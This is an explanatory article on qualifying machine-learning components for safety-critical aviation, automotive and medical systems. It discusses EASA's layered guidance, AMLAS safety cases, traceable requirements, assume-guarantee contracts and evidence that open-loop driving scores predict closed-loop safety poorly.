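# Qualifying machine-learning components as part of a system, in proportion to what their failure could cause

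## What is being qualified: model, component and system

Qualifying a machine-learning component means showing, with evidence, that equipment containing a trained mathematical model is fit for a stated use under stated conditions. The task arises wherever safety depends on such a model, for example one that finds a runway in a camera image, steers a spacecraft or reads a medical scan. Engineers developed the established methods of proving safety for software whose rules somebody wrote down, whereas a trained model learns its behaviour from examples. The amount of evidence needed depends on the harm a failure could cause, which safety engineers express as an assurance level.

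Assurance is the work that qualification and certification rely on. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines development assurance as planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. Qualification uses that work to show that something is suitable for a particular use. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance of that demonstration. A developer who follows published guidance fully may have a good case and still be refused a certificate, and EASA's own guidance on machine learning carries a disclaimer to that effect.

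### From system to model

That guidance is a concept paper, not a regulation. AIN (2024), an aviation news outlet, reported in March 2024 that the second issue had just been released. EASA has since opened a third issue for comment, which covers more techniques and more autonomous systems. EASA (2026) still called the third issue "Proposed" in a paper for a September 2026 conference.

The second issue divides a system that uses machine learning into layers. ECSS, the body through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry write common space standards, adopted the same layers in its *Machine learning handbook* (2024). One of EASA's worked examples, Daedalean's Visual Landing System, shows what each layer contains. This system gives pilots of small aircraft landing guidance in daylight and good visibility, using a forward-looking camera as its only external sensor. It computes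 from the images how far the aircraft is above, below or to the side of the correct approach path, much as a radio-based instrument landing system does.

| Layer | What it contains | In the Visual Landing System |
|---|---|---|
| System | Several subsystems, at least one of which uses machine learning | Camera, image-processing subsystem and cockpit display |
| Subsystem | At least one ML component, with conventional hardware and software | The processing unit with the network, the conventional image software, the monitoring functions and the links to other aircraft equipment |
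| ML component | The model, the item that holds it, and the pre-processing and post-processing it needs | The network, the code that prepares each image, and the code that tracks the runway and filters the computed position |
| Model | A mathematical function with fixed parameters | A neural network that turns an image into the position and shape of a runway |

EASA calls the third layer an "AI/ML constituent". The model is a small part of the landing system. The system's functional breakdown lists 22 functions at the lowest level, and the neural network performs two of them, detecting the runway in an image and computing the runway's geometry from a cropped image. The camera performs three functions and the display two. The other fifteen, including the decision whether to show any guidance, run on the main processing unit.

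Post-processing usually belongs in the same component as the model because it changes how often the model's errors reach the rest of the system, and in what form. If the network misplaced the runway in one frame and its output went straight to the display, the guidance would jump. The tracking and filtering code combines successive frames, so it can damp an isolated error before anything else on the aircraft receives it. If badly tuned, it could also keep outputting a wrong position after the network's output had become correct again. EASA therefore has applicants estimate the model's failure probabilities first and then analyse how post-processing modifies them, usually for the better. A failure rate for the network alone would not describe the output the pilot sees. Pre-processing also belongs in the component, because changing an image's crop, brightness or contrast changes the network's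 input.

The boundary is still partly a matter of judgement. ECSS puts it around whatever the model's output might affect, and leaves its exact position to a failure mode and effects analysis, a study of how each part can fail and how that affects the rest. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same boundary for ML software in general, around a data pipeline, the trained model and, optionally, post-processing. They place the monitor that raises alerts about drifting data outside the component. Four members of the team also sorted 80 groups of quality attributes by where a developer can test them, and assigned ten groups strictly to the whole system. Co-existence, the ability to share a computer with other software without harming it, is one attribute that a component developer cannot evaluate alone.

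Even the word "model" can refer to either the trained model or the inference model. Training, usually on a cluster of powerful processors, produces the trained model. Engineers then adapt it to the flight hardware to produce the inference model. They may remove connections or store numbers with less precision, and either change can alter the outputs. The landing system's developers therefore claimed little credit for the training environment and did most of their verification on the inference model in the environment where it runs.

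### Hazards, failure conditions and operating conditions

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft too low on its approach. A failure condition is a state of the whole system, caused by one or more failures, that can harm people, property or the mission. EASA counts both loss of a function and malfunction as failures, and in a cockpit the two can have very different effects. If the landing guidance disappears in good visibility, the pilot can look out of the window, but if it stays on the display with a believable error, the pilot may follow it.

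Severity describes how serious the effect of a failure condition is. Aviation uses the classes Catastrophic, Hazardous, Major and Minor. ECSS also has four classes, ranging from loss of life or of the system, through loss of the mission, to minor degradation of the mission. Severity is assigned to the failure condition, not to the model. In EASA's example, the landing system can contribute to failure conditions up to Hazardous when it serves as a display for the pilot. If its output went to an autopilot, the applicant would have to consider more severe ones, even with the same network.

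All of this requires an operational design domain, which is a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. EASA, which adapted the term from road-vehicle automation, uses it only for the ML component and calls the wider description for the system an operational domain. The landing system's operational domain covers conditions such as altitude, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The component's domain adds the brightness and contrast of the image, which a pilot would not think to list. It also has to specify the range of each condition and their distribution, that is, how often each occurs and which occur together. EASA does not prescribe how to derive the component's domain from the system's. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, proposes a procedure that starts from the system's operational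 domain and a breakdown of its functions.

### Random failure and systematic error

Hardware fails at random. A solder joint cracks or a memory chip wears out, and although nobody can predict when a given unit will fail, records from many units yield a failure rate per hour. A systematic error is a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation. Every copy contains it from the first day, and it causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. An identical spare protects against a cracked joint but not against a design mistake, because the spare contains the same mistake.

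In aviation, safety analysts quantify hardware failures but, as EASA explains, they do not quantify the reliability of software as such. They rely on disciplined development to reduce the risk of errors to an acceptable level, and on the system's architecture to contain any errors that remain. In the probability calculation, a digital function's contribution comes from the hardware that runs it and the reliability of its inputs.

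A neural network with fixed weights does not fit neatly into this scheme. It is deterministic in EASA's sense, meaning that identical inputs produce identical outputs. Its errors are therefore systematic. If it misplaces the runway in one image, it will do so every time it processes that image, in every aircraft. ECSS nevertheless describes machine learning as stochastic, or subject to chance. This description fits training, because random starting weights can lead to different models from the same data. ECSS itself places the stochastic element in the training phase "but also sometimes during operation". A model that keeps learning in service would be an example of chance during operation. EASA's second issue excludes such models and covers only those that developers freeze before approval.

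For a frozen model, the chance lies in what arrives at the input. Nobody knows which image the camera will deliver next, but some images are more common than others. Write *f* for the model and *D* for the distribution of inputs in use. The failure probability is then

*p* = P( *f*(*X*) is unacceptable ), with *X* drawn from *D*.

Here *p* is the share of inputs on which the fixed function gives a bad output, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose a network fails on 1 image in 1,000 in ordinary light and on 20 in 1,000 when the sun is low. If the sun is low in 5% of images, *p* is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.00195. If it is low in 30%, *p* is 0.0067, so the same network fails more than three times as often.

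One could use the same reasoning to assign a failure probability to an ordinary program with a known bug. Aviation has chosen not to, and there is a case for the same restraint with machine learning, since the estimate is only as good as the knowledge of *D*. However, a software team can usually correct a bug once they find it, while developers of an image-recognition model expect some errors to remain after all their work. Without an estimate of how many, the safety analysis would be incomplete. Where a quantitative assessment is necessary, EASA says applicants should use performance measurements to estimate conservatively how probable each failure mode of the component is. It acknowledges in a footnote that connecting probability in machine learning with probability in safety analysis is difficult and needs further investigation.

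### Where learning breaks the chain of evidence

Trust in conventional safety-critical software rests on a chain of documents and checks, which Goodloe of NASA's Langley Research Center describes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Engineers collect the requirements and analyse the hazards. From these they derive what Goodloe calls an actionable specification, one precise enough to determine what would count as wrong behaviour. Written formally, it consists of a statement ψ about the starting conditions and a statement φ about the result. The software is correct if, whenever it starts with ψ true, it finishes with φ true. The team refines the specification into a design and the design into code, and at each step it must show which requirement each element serves. Reviewers can then check the code against the requirements it serves. Strict coding rules, such as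 a ban on requesting memory while the program runs, make this easier.

Testing helps trace the code back to the requirements. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. For the most critical airborne software, the standard DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage, which includes showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if a rule sounds a warning when the aircraft is below 200 feet and the landing gear is up, three tests are enough to show this: low with the gear up (warning), low with the gear down (no warning), and high with the gear up (no warning). If no test reaches some branch of the code, either a requirement or a test is missing, or the program contains behaviour that nobody asked for.

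Much of this chain still applies to a learned model. Engineers can write requirements for the landing system and pass them down to its subsystems, and even to the ML component, for example as a maximum error in the position of the runway's corners. The code that executes the network is ordinary code that they can review and test. The chain breaks between the component's requirement and the model's parameters. EASA also places the break there, saying that assurance of the system can stay based on requirements, but the layers that rely on learning need significantly different methods.

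Goodloe traces the trouble to the missing specification. A developer may have many gigabytes of bird photographs, but it is unclear what a specification of a hummingbird would look like. The examples serve as the specification instead, but they define the right answer only for themselves, so no written rule determines whether the output for a new image is correct. A reviewer also cannot trace any one of the millions of weights to a requirement. Tests that activate every neuron are easy to construct, but Goodloe considers this coverage not very meaningful, because a network's code has little branching and differences in behaviour come from the numerical values.

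The break is worse for some models than for others. Engineers have long known how to build collision-avoidance equipment by conventional means, so they can write an actionable specification for a learned version and test against it. Some properties of image classifiers also have exact definitions. The best known is local robustness. A network *N* is robust at an input *x*₀ if it gives every input within a small distance δ of *x*₀ the same label as *x*₀. Software tools can prove this for small networks. But a network that answered "no runway" to every image would pass, because the property requires only that the label stay the same, not that it be correct. Goodloe recommends starting with systems that have actionable specifications. This is sound advice, but it leaves out perception, where engineers most want machine learning because no conventional method works.

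In 2021, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aerospace, issued a statement of concerns about applying existing standards to machine learning. The American edition, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), was meant to review the standards then used to approve safety-critical software, hardware and systems, assess whether they were compatible with typical machine-learning development, and outline what a new standard would need. The two organisations' joint working group on artificial intelligence has been drafting one since. EASA's interim answer is "learning assurance". Its definition closely follows that of development assurance, but the ML component must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and be shown to generalise to data it has not seen before.

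## Why a model cannot be qualified apart from its system

EASA's definition leaves the level of performance open, and nothing inside a model determines what it should be. The argument for looking to the system, both to set the level and to interpret the test results, has four steps:

1. Harm occurs at the level of the system.
2. The same model error has different consequences in different systems.
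3. A measured error rate holds only for the mix of inputs that the system and its surroundings supply.
4. A model-level result therefore supports a safety claim only together with assumptions about the system.

Developers can still test a model alone, and they should. The argument concerns what they may conclude from the result.

### From a model's error to harm

A model's output can hurt someone only if it passes through other software and leads a machine or a person to do something dangerous. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that detects stop signs with a camera. The detector processes each video frame separately, and the software that decides when to brake receives results from many frames as the car approaches a sign. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 5% of frames. If the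 misses are scattered, so that it misses each sign in about one frame out of twenty, the car will probably stop every time. If it instead misses one sign in twenty in every frame, perhaps because branches cover that sign, its miss rate is still 5%, but the car drives through the junction.

An output can count as correct and still be hazardous. Paterson and colleagues mention a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose hazard became apparent only after deployment. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous, and so pass a test of classification accuracy, while marking too little of the tissue on the map it produced.

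The consequences of an error also depend on where the model is used. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, point out that missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one. In medicine, a missed tumour matters less if a second reader will look at the same scan. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, therefore want developers of a cancer-screening model to document how much an independent clinician scrutinises its output. Building the consequences into the model's score, for example by counting only missed pedestrians who are in the car's path, would make the score depend on the car as well as the model, because the path depends on the planned route, the speed and the brakes.

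The mix of inputs matters as much, as it did for the network that failed more often in low sun. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 0.1% of people by day and 5% at night. It is first used on a school bus, where 2% of encounters with pedestrians happen at night. In 100,000 encounters it misses 98 people by day and 100 at night, or about 0.2% overall. A taxi company then installs the same detector in its cars, where 40% of encounters happen at night. It now misses 60 people by day and 2,000 at night per 100,000 encounters, or about 2.1% overall. Both figures are correct, but a supplier who quoted the bus figure to the taxi company would understate the miss rate tenfold. Quoting separate day and night rates would help, but the night rate would still depend on how many encounters happened on lit streets and how many on country lanes.

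Hospitals regularly face this problem. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee, gives the example of an imaging model trained at a university hospital and deployed at one with very different patients, such as military veterans. Training tends to reach a low overall error rate by accepting worse performance on cases that are rare in the training data, so errors increase where those cases are common. The mix of patients can also change while the equipment stays the same. Hawkins and colleagues note that models predicting deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 are highly sensitive to the criteria for admission, which vary with how full the unit is.

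These points fit into one formula. Divide the conditions of use into situations *s*. Let *w*ₛ be the share of encounters that occur in situation *s*, *p*ₛ the model's miss rate there, and *h*ₛ the probability that a miss there leads to harm. Then

harm per encounter = Σ *w*ₛ × *p*ₛ × *h*ₛ.

Tests of the model can estimate only *p*ₛ. The weights *w*ₛ depend on where and when people use the system, and *h*ₛ depends on the system's brakes, other sensors and users. To get from a test result to a safety claim, someone has to measure or assume both *w*ₛ and *h*ₛ.

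### The case for system engineering

The National Academies committee reached a similar conclusion by comparing a good image classifier's 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which it called a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose because the 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper and counts images, while safety targets usually count failures per hour or per demand. Still, the two error rates are more than seven orders of magnitude apart, so the gap is large even allowing for that imprecision.

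The committee does not expect existing ML methods alone to close the gap, so it wants engineers to design systems that meet the target even though the component cannot. They could add radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, for conditions where cameras do badly. They could also have the component report its uncertainty and the system act on it. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it can slow down, which gives it more time and a better view. At night it could turn up its headlights. Both responses improve the images that the model receives next, so the model's error rate depends partly on the rest of the car.

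A component's accuracy target is therefore a design decision about the whole system. The National Academies report describes it as a trade-off among the cost of collecting data, the error rate that remains, and the cost and complexity of mitigating errors elsewhere. The committee also wants developers to break the operating conditions into scenarios and train for a verified level of accuracy in each, so that the model does not improve on common cases by getting worse on rare ones. The surrounding system can fail too. For example, a car needs to detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for, and if that detector also relies on machine learning, it will make errors.

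### How AMLAS builds the system into the argument

AMLAS, from guidance by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for an ML component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The team develops the safety case alongside the component in six stages, returning to earlier stages when the results require it.

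The first stage, scoping, starts with the safety requirements of the system, its architecture, its surroundings and the component's role. From these the team decides which requirements the component must meet, and words them so that they would apply equally to a component without any machine learning. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues begin with the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many frames the camera delivers, how the decision software combines them, and how much distance the car needs to stop in bad conditions. They arrive at three illustrative requirements:

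- The detector shall find a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a sign where none exists shall be below 1% in each frame.
- The detector shall place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A car with weaker brakes would need more than 80 metres. If a conventional part of the system also detects stop signs, the guidance allows the team to set less demanding requirements for the ML component. The team can do the same if a human can step in, but it must take account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine.

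In the second stage the team translates these requirements into measures that ML developers use. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many false alarms it raises and how well it positions its boxes in the image. The score must stay at or above 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. The team must then validate the translation, by expert review or by simulating a system that meets the new requirements.

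This translation is the weakest part of the example. In a single combined score, a good result on missed signs can mask a poor one on false alarms. The score also measures how much two boxes overlap in an image, while the original requirement is in metres. Paterson and colleagues propose to show that any box that scores too low to pass also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. A safety argument needs the reverse, that any sign placed more than 1.2 metres off will score too low to pass.

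Facts about the car also enter the later stages:

- **Data management.** The data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example the images come from Germany and from a different camera, but the car will drive in Britain. The team therefore has to remove signs that British roads do not use and argue that the two cameras are comparable.
- **Model learning.** Several candidate models meet the requirements. To choose between them, the team has to weigh missed signs against false ones by their effect on the vehicle.
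- **Verification.** The team uses data that played no part in development, and deliberately includes more of the hard cases. A score on such data is not the failure rate on the road, for the same reason that the bus's miss rate is not the taxi's.
- **Deployment.** Engineers record their assumptions about the hardware, the software and the inputs, repeat the tests on the car's own computer, and plan how to monitor the component in service.

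Researchers, including Hawkins, have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, to emergency braking for pedestrians and to wildfire alerts. These cases show that people can follow the method, but not that it makes systems safer. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also find that AMLAS gives little detail on how to write a good ML safety requirement. More fundamentally, the AMLAS argument contains an explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers gave the component the right requirements. Only the safety case for the whole system can support that assumption, so the finished case for the component is still conditional on it.

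### A traceable requirement for lane detection

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill in the missing detail. Its example is a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second. A learned model finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker works out the car's sideways position, and a controller steers.

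They start with a requirement on the whole system, that the probability of the car leaving its safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. For perception, this becomes a limit on the estimated sideways position, which must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Further steps lead to requirements that an ML developer can test:

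| Measure | What it means for lane markings | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all the model's decisions that are correct | At least 0.889 |
| Recall | Share of real markings that the model detects | Above 0.910 |
| Precision | Share of detections that are real markings | Above 0.995 |

An engineer can trace the requirement that recall exceed 0.910 through recorded justifications to the safe area on the road. This is clearly better than an accuracy target chosen because it seemed high.

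The accuracy required of the model also depends on the rest of the system. Shahbeigi and colleagues first calculated a target of 0.973, then relaxed it to 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They cite validation results and mitigations elsewhere in the architecture, but leave the full derivations to later work and do not show how much of the relaxation each mitigation justifies. Their limits on recall and precision still use 0.973.

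The original 0.973 is doubtful as well. One can reproduce it by multiplying 143 failure probabilities, one for each frame and each 5% larger than the last, but about halfway through the sequence the "probability" exceeds 1. The requirement is therefore traceable to the system, but its number is not yet reliable.

### Parts qualified out of context

A serious objection is that industry routinely qualifies parts without knowing where they will be used. A chip maker sells the same microcontroller to many carmakers and could hardly repeat all the safety work for every vehicle. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, accommodates this with the "safety element out of context", a safety-related part that a supplier develops without designing it for a specific vehicle function.

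The supplier assumes which safety requirements the part will have to meet, how stringent they will be, and what will surround the part in the vehicle. It develops and verifies the part against these assumptions and gives them to the carmaker in writing. For a microcontroller, the assumptions might include a supply voltage within a certain range and a separate watchdog circuit that resets the chip if it hangs. The carmaker then checks each assumption against the actual vehicle. If one does not hold, the carmaker has to change the vehicle, have the part changed, or show that the difference is harmless.

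This is real qualification evidence, and it saves much repeated work. It also fits the fourth step of the argument, because the supplier's result comes with its assumptions. The practice does refute the stronger claim that nobody can establish anything useful about a component before choosing its system.

Assume-guarantee contracts make the same idea precise. A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), and a component satisfies it if the guarantee *G* holds whenever the assumption *A* holds. To rely on *G*, an integrator must show that *A* holds in the system. One component's guarantee can serve as another's assumption. For example, a planner's contract may assume a limit on how many people go undetected, and the detector's contract may guarantee it.

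An ML component's guarantee is usually a probability, so the assumption behind it has to cover the mix of inputs. The supplier of the invented pedestrian detector could promise miss rates of 0.1% by day and 5% at night, and let each buyer calculate an overall rate from its own mix of day and night use. Or it could promise only that the miss rate will not exceed 5%, which holds for any mix as long as the day and night rates are right. But the school bus's designers would then have to plan for a miss rate 25 times the one the bus would have.

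### Conditioning the guarantee on the situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, develop a contract of the first kind. They divide the operational design domain into situations, each a combination of conditions such as weather and time of day. For each situation they estimate how likely the component is to behave correctly, and they keep a separate figure for how uncertain that estimate is. With *r* successes and *f* failures, and no prior reason to expect either, the two figures are

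estimate = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *f* + 2) and uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *f* + 2).

Weighting the situations by how often each is likely to occur then gives an overall figure for the component. In service, the system may not be able to determine with certainty which situation it is in. If it estimates an 80% chance of rain, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather.

Herd and colleagues tried this with an object detector on a public collection of driving images. Their results for detecting people were as follows.

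| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

An engineer who saw only the pooled result would have a precise figure but would not know that the detector missed most people in fog at dawn or dusk. The result for those conditions comes from 22 people, which is too few to estimate the true rate precisely but enough to justify more testing or a restriction on use.

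The experiment does not show how well the method would predict the miss rate of a fleet that drives in a different mix of conditions, which is what matters most to a buyer. When Herd and colleagues weighted the situations and combined them, they got 0.653, the same as simple pooling, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. The two results are expected to agree if the weights come from the same images as the counts.

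The method is also hard to scale, because ten conditions with three possible values each would give 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the whole test. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that they count every miss equally, although missing a nearby pedestrian is worse than missing a distant one who is mostly hidden. They have so far applied the method to single components and leave joining the contracts of several components to future work.

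### What the supplier can prove and what the integrator must add

The division of work for a pedestrian detector might look like this:

| Subject | What the supplier can show alone | What the integrator must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Miss rates with a stated camera and image processing | The vehicle's camera, its mounting and its processing deliver comparable images |
| Conditions of use | Miss rates in each listed situation | How often each situation occurs, and that the list omits nothing important |
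| Computing | Correct execution on a named processor and software library | The vehicle uses the same ones, or the differences are harmless |
| Runs of errors | How long misses last in recorded sequences | What the planner and brakes do during such a run |
| Other safeguards | Which conditions raise the miss rate | The other sensors do not fail in the same conditions |

The objection is strong, because the supplier's column contains most of the specialist ML work. But the assumptions in the integrator's column are much harder to check than those for a microcontroller. An engineer can measure a supply voltage but cannot as easily confirm that a list of situations covers everything a car will meet. Herd and colleagues concede that their overall figure takes no account of conditions nobody has encountered or thought of, and the National Academies committee found that some assumptions behind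 detecting novel inputs cannot be checked before deployment. The integrator will have to use evidence from service to show that part of such a contract is met.

A supplier can prove even less about a model that controls the whole machine. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error which actions to take. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination before its energy runs out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. Engineers have to judge whole journeys, because the safety of any single wheel command depends on the commands that follow. The paper uses the vehicle's requirements, unchanged, as the model's requirements. To test the model against them, a supplier would need the vehicle and its surroundings, or a faithful simulation of both.

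## Does a more accurate model make a safer system?

A more accurate model often makes a safer system, but a better score on recorded data is weak evidence that the system is safer. Driving research offers the most direct evidence, because researchers can score the same model in two ways. In open-loop testing, they feed the model recorded sensor data and score each output separately, so its outputs never affect its later inputs. In closed-loop testing, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and each decision changes the sensor data it receives next.

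Studies usually use a correlation coefficient to summarise how well the two kinds of score agree. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 if the scores are unrelated, and negative if models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. Either measure can help a developer choose between models, but neither gives the failure rate that a safety case needs.

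### Early comparisons

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer from camera images in the driving simulator CARLA, while an expert program controlled the throttle and brake. They then tested each model on 25 trips in a town that was not in its training data. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between lower mean squared steering error and more completed trips was only 0.39. Two models had the same error in that town, 0.0066, yet one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

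The correlation depended heavily on the choice of test data. Adding drives with deliberate steering disturbances raised it to 0.54, and adding images from side cameras raised it to 0.77. These images resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course, so they test whether the model can recover.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* that large open-loop errors always led to severe safety violations when the network steered, but that open-loop tests missed many violations that closed-loop tests found. The pass marks in a related case study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), may explain the missed violations. A network passed the open-loop test if its average steering error stayed below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane's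 centre. A car can drift more than a metre while the average error remains small. Open-loop testing can therefore give good reason to reject a model, but it is not enough to accept one.

### Scores designed to predict driving

Researchers have since designed open-loop scores to follow closed-loop results more closely. The best known comes from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark that gives a model one recorded moment and asks for a four-second plan. Software simulates the car following that plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

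*NC* × *DAC* × (5 *TTC* + 2 *C* + 5 *EP*) / 12.

*NC* measures how well the vehicle avoids at-fault collisions, *DAC* how well it stays on the drivable area, *TTC* the time margin before a collision, *C* comfort and *EP* progress. The first two terms multiply the rest, so a crash can reduce the whole score to zero.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage. They rendered artificial camera views from positions near the one the human driver reached after four seconds. The model plans again from these views, and the views closest to where its first plan ended count most. Across 83 planners, the correlation with closed-loop results was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. However, the planners in this check received the true positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the result is weak evidence about errors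 in perception. The set also included ten simple planners that assume constant motion, and a high correlation is easier to get across such a wide range of quality than among leading models with similar scores.

The older scores tracked driving performance less closely when the driving became harder. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of a model on longer CARLA routes. For two measures that ignore small steering errors, they found correlations of 0.22 and 0.56, where Codevilla and colleagues had found about 0.65 for both. Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors on images where the model was uncertain, which they measured by how much its output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. But the team tuned the new score's weights, and some of the variants were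 deliberately degraded copies. In a test with a small remote-controlled car on longer routes, a plain average error tracked the driving score more closely than the new score did.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The full NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive results. Its collision term alone had a correlation of 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on that term. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving. The paper attributes this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation is doubtful because the paper also reports that the scoring protocol it used counts slow driving separately.

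Their closed-loop measure also combines safety with progress along the route. Bench2Drive multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. A car that stops safely halfway gets the same score, 50%, as one that finishes the route after hitting a pedestrian. A correlation with this score is therefore evidence about general driving ability, and only indirect evidence about harm.

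### Turns passed on paper and failed on the road

Results published in late 2026 are less encouraging. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same trained models in three simulators that rebuild real streets from recorded drives. The table shows the six models that have scores on all the benchmarks. The first column is open loop and the other three are closed loop, each with its own scale.

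| Model | NAVSIM, version 2 | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| Lao Siji | 88.7 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| openpilot, as shipped | 80.5 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

The rank correlation between NAVSIM scores and those on the other benchmarks is −0.60 for AlpaSim, 0.54 for HUGSIM and 0.09 for Odyssey. With only six models, chance could produce any of these values. The comparison is also uneven, because developers had trained Lao Siji, the team's own model, and py123d_garage on the kind of scenes that AlpaSim uses. Still, a buyer who chose by NAVSIM score would have picked a model that did poorly on AlpaSim.

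In *LaWanle*, the same group (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) then studied only turns at junctions, collecting 269 from the three simulators. For four publicly released models, 86% to 95% of the plans for turns on NAVSIM passed a strict test. When the same models drove, they passed 9% to 68% of the turns under a more lenient rule, depending on the model and simulator. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100%. Most failures involved no other vehicle. Typically the car left the road, failed to take the turn or stalled.

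Results also differed between simulators. WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns on HUGSIM and 9% on AlpaSim, and models generally did best on the benchmark their developers had used. A closed-loop score therefore also depends on the simulator, and nobody has shown which of these simulators best predicts results on real roads.

### How a small error becomes a failure

A model's errors can accumulate when it drives. A model that learns by imitation is trained on views of the road from positions that human drivers reached. After a mistake, it may face a view unlike anything in its training data and make a larger mistake. Suppose a model errs on 1 in 1,000 decisions and makes 10 decisions a second for 30 seconds. On recorded data, it would make 0.3 errors on average over the 300 decisions. When it drives, the expected number is about 41 in the worst case, where every decision after the first error is also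 wrong.

Real models usually recover from some errors, but when they drive, they meet harder situations than those in their training data. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that the driving model SimLingo came much closer to collisions in closed-loop tests than its training examples did.

The direction of the errors matters too. Two models that are each wrong by 2° in heading at every moment have the same average error, whichever way the errors point. If the errors alternate left and right ten times a second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second stays within a few centimetres of its path. If they all point left and nothing corrects them, the car is about one metre off after three seconds.

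Some errors matter only at a particular place. Gao and colleagues rotated a car by 4° towards each model's weaker side at the entrance to a junction, and three models failed between 18% and 32% of the turns they had otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs. For turns that had failed, the team also corrected each plan by the car's heading error, which was typically less than 2°. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, while corrections of the same size in a random direction rescued three. The models had been correcting their heading too little when it affected the outcome of the turn.

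Averages can hide such moments because most driving is uneventful. On real dashboard videos, Codevilla and colleagues found that the best of three models chose the right action 83% of the time overall but only 51% in turns. Closed-loop averages have the same weakness. WA-JEPA and py123d_garage both scored 0.46 on HUGSIM, yet one passed 68% of the turns and the other 51%.

The system's performance also depends on the component that receives the model's output. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that a plan can score well but be hard for the car's controller to follow. In one of the *LaWanle* tests, changing only the controller halved the number of turns that the team's own model passed.

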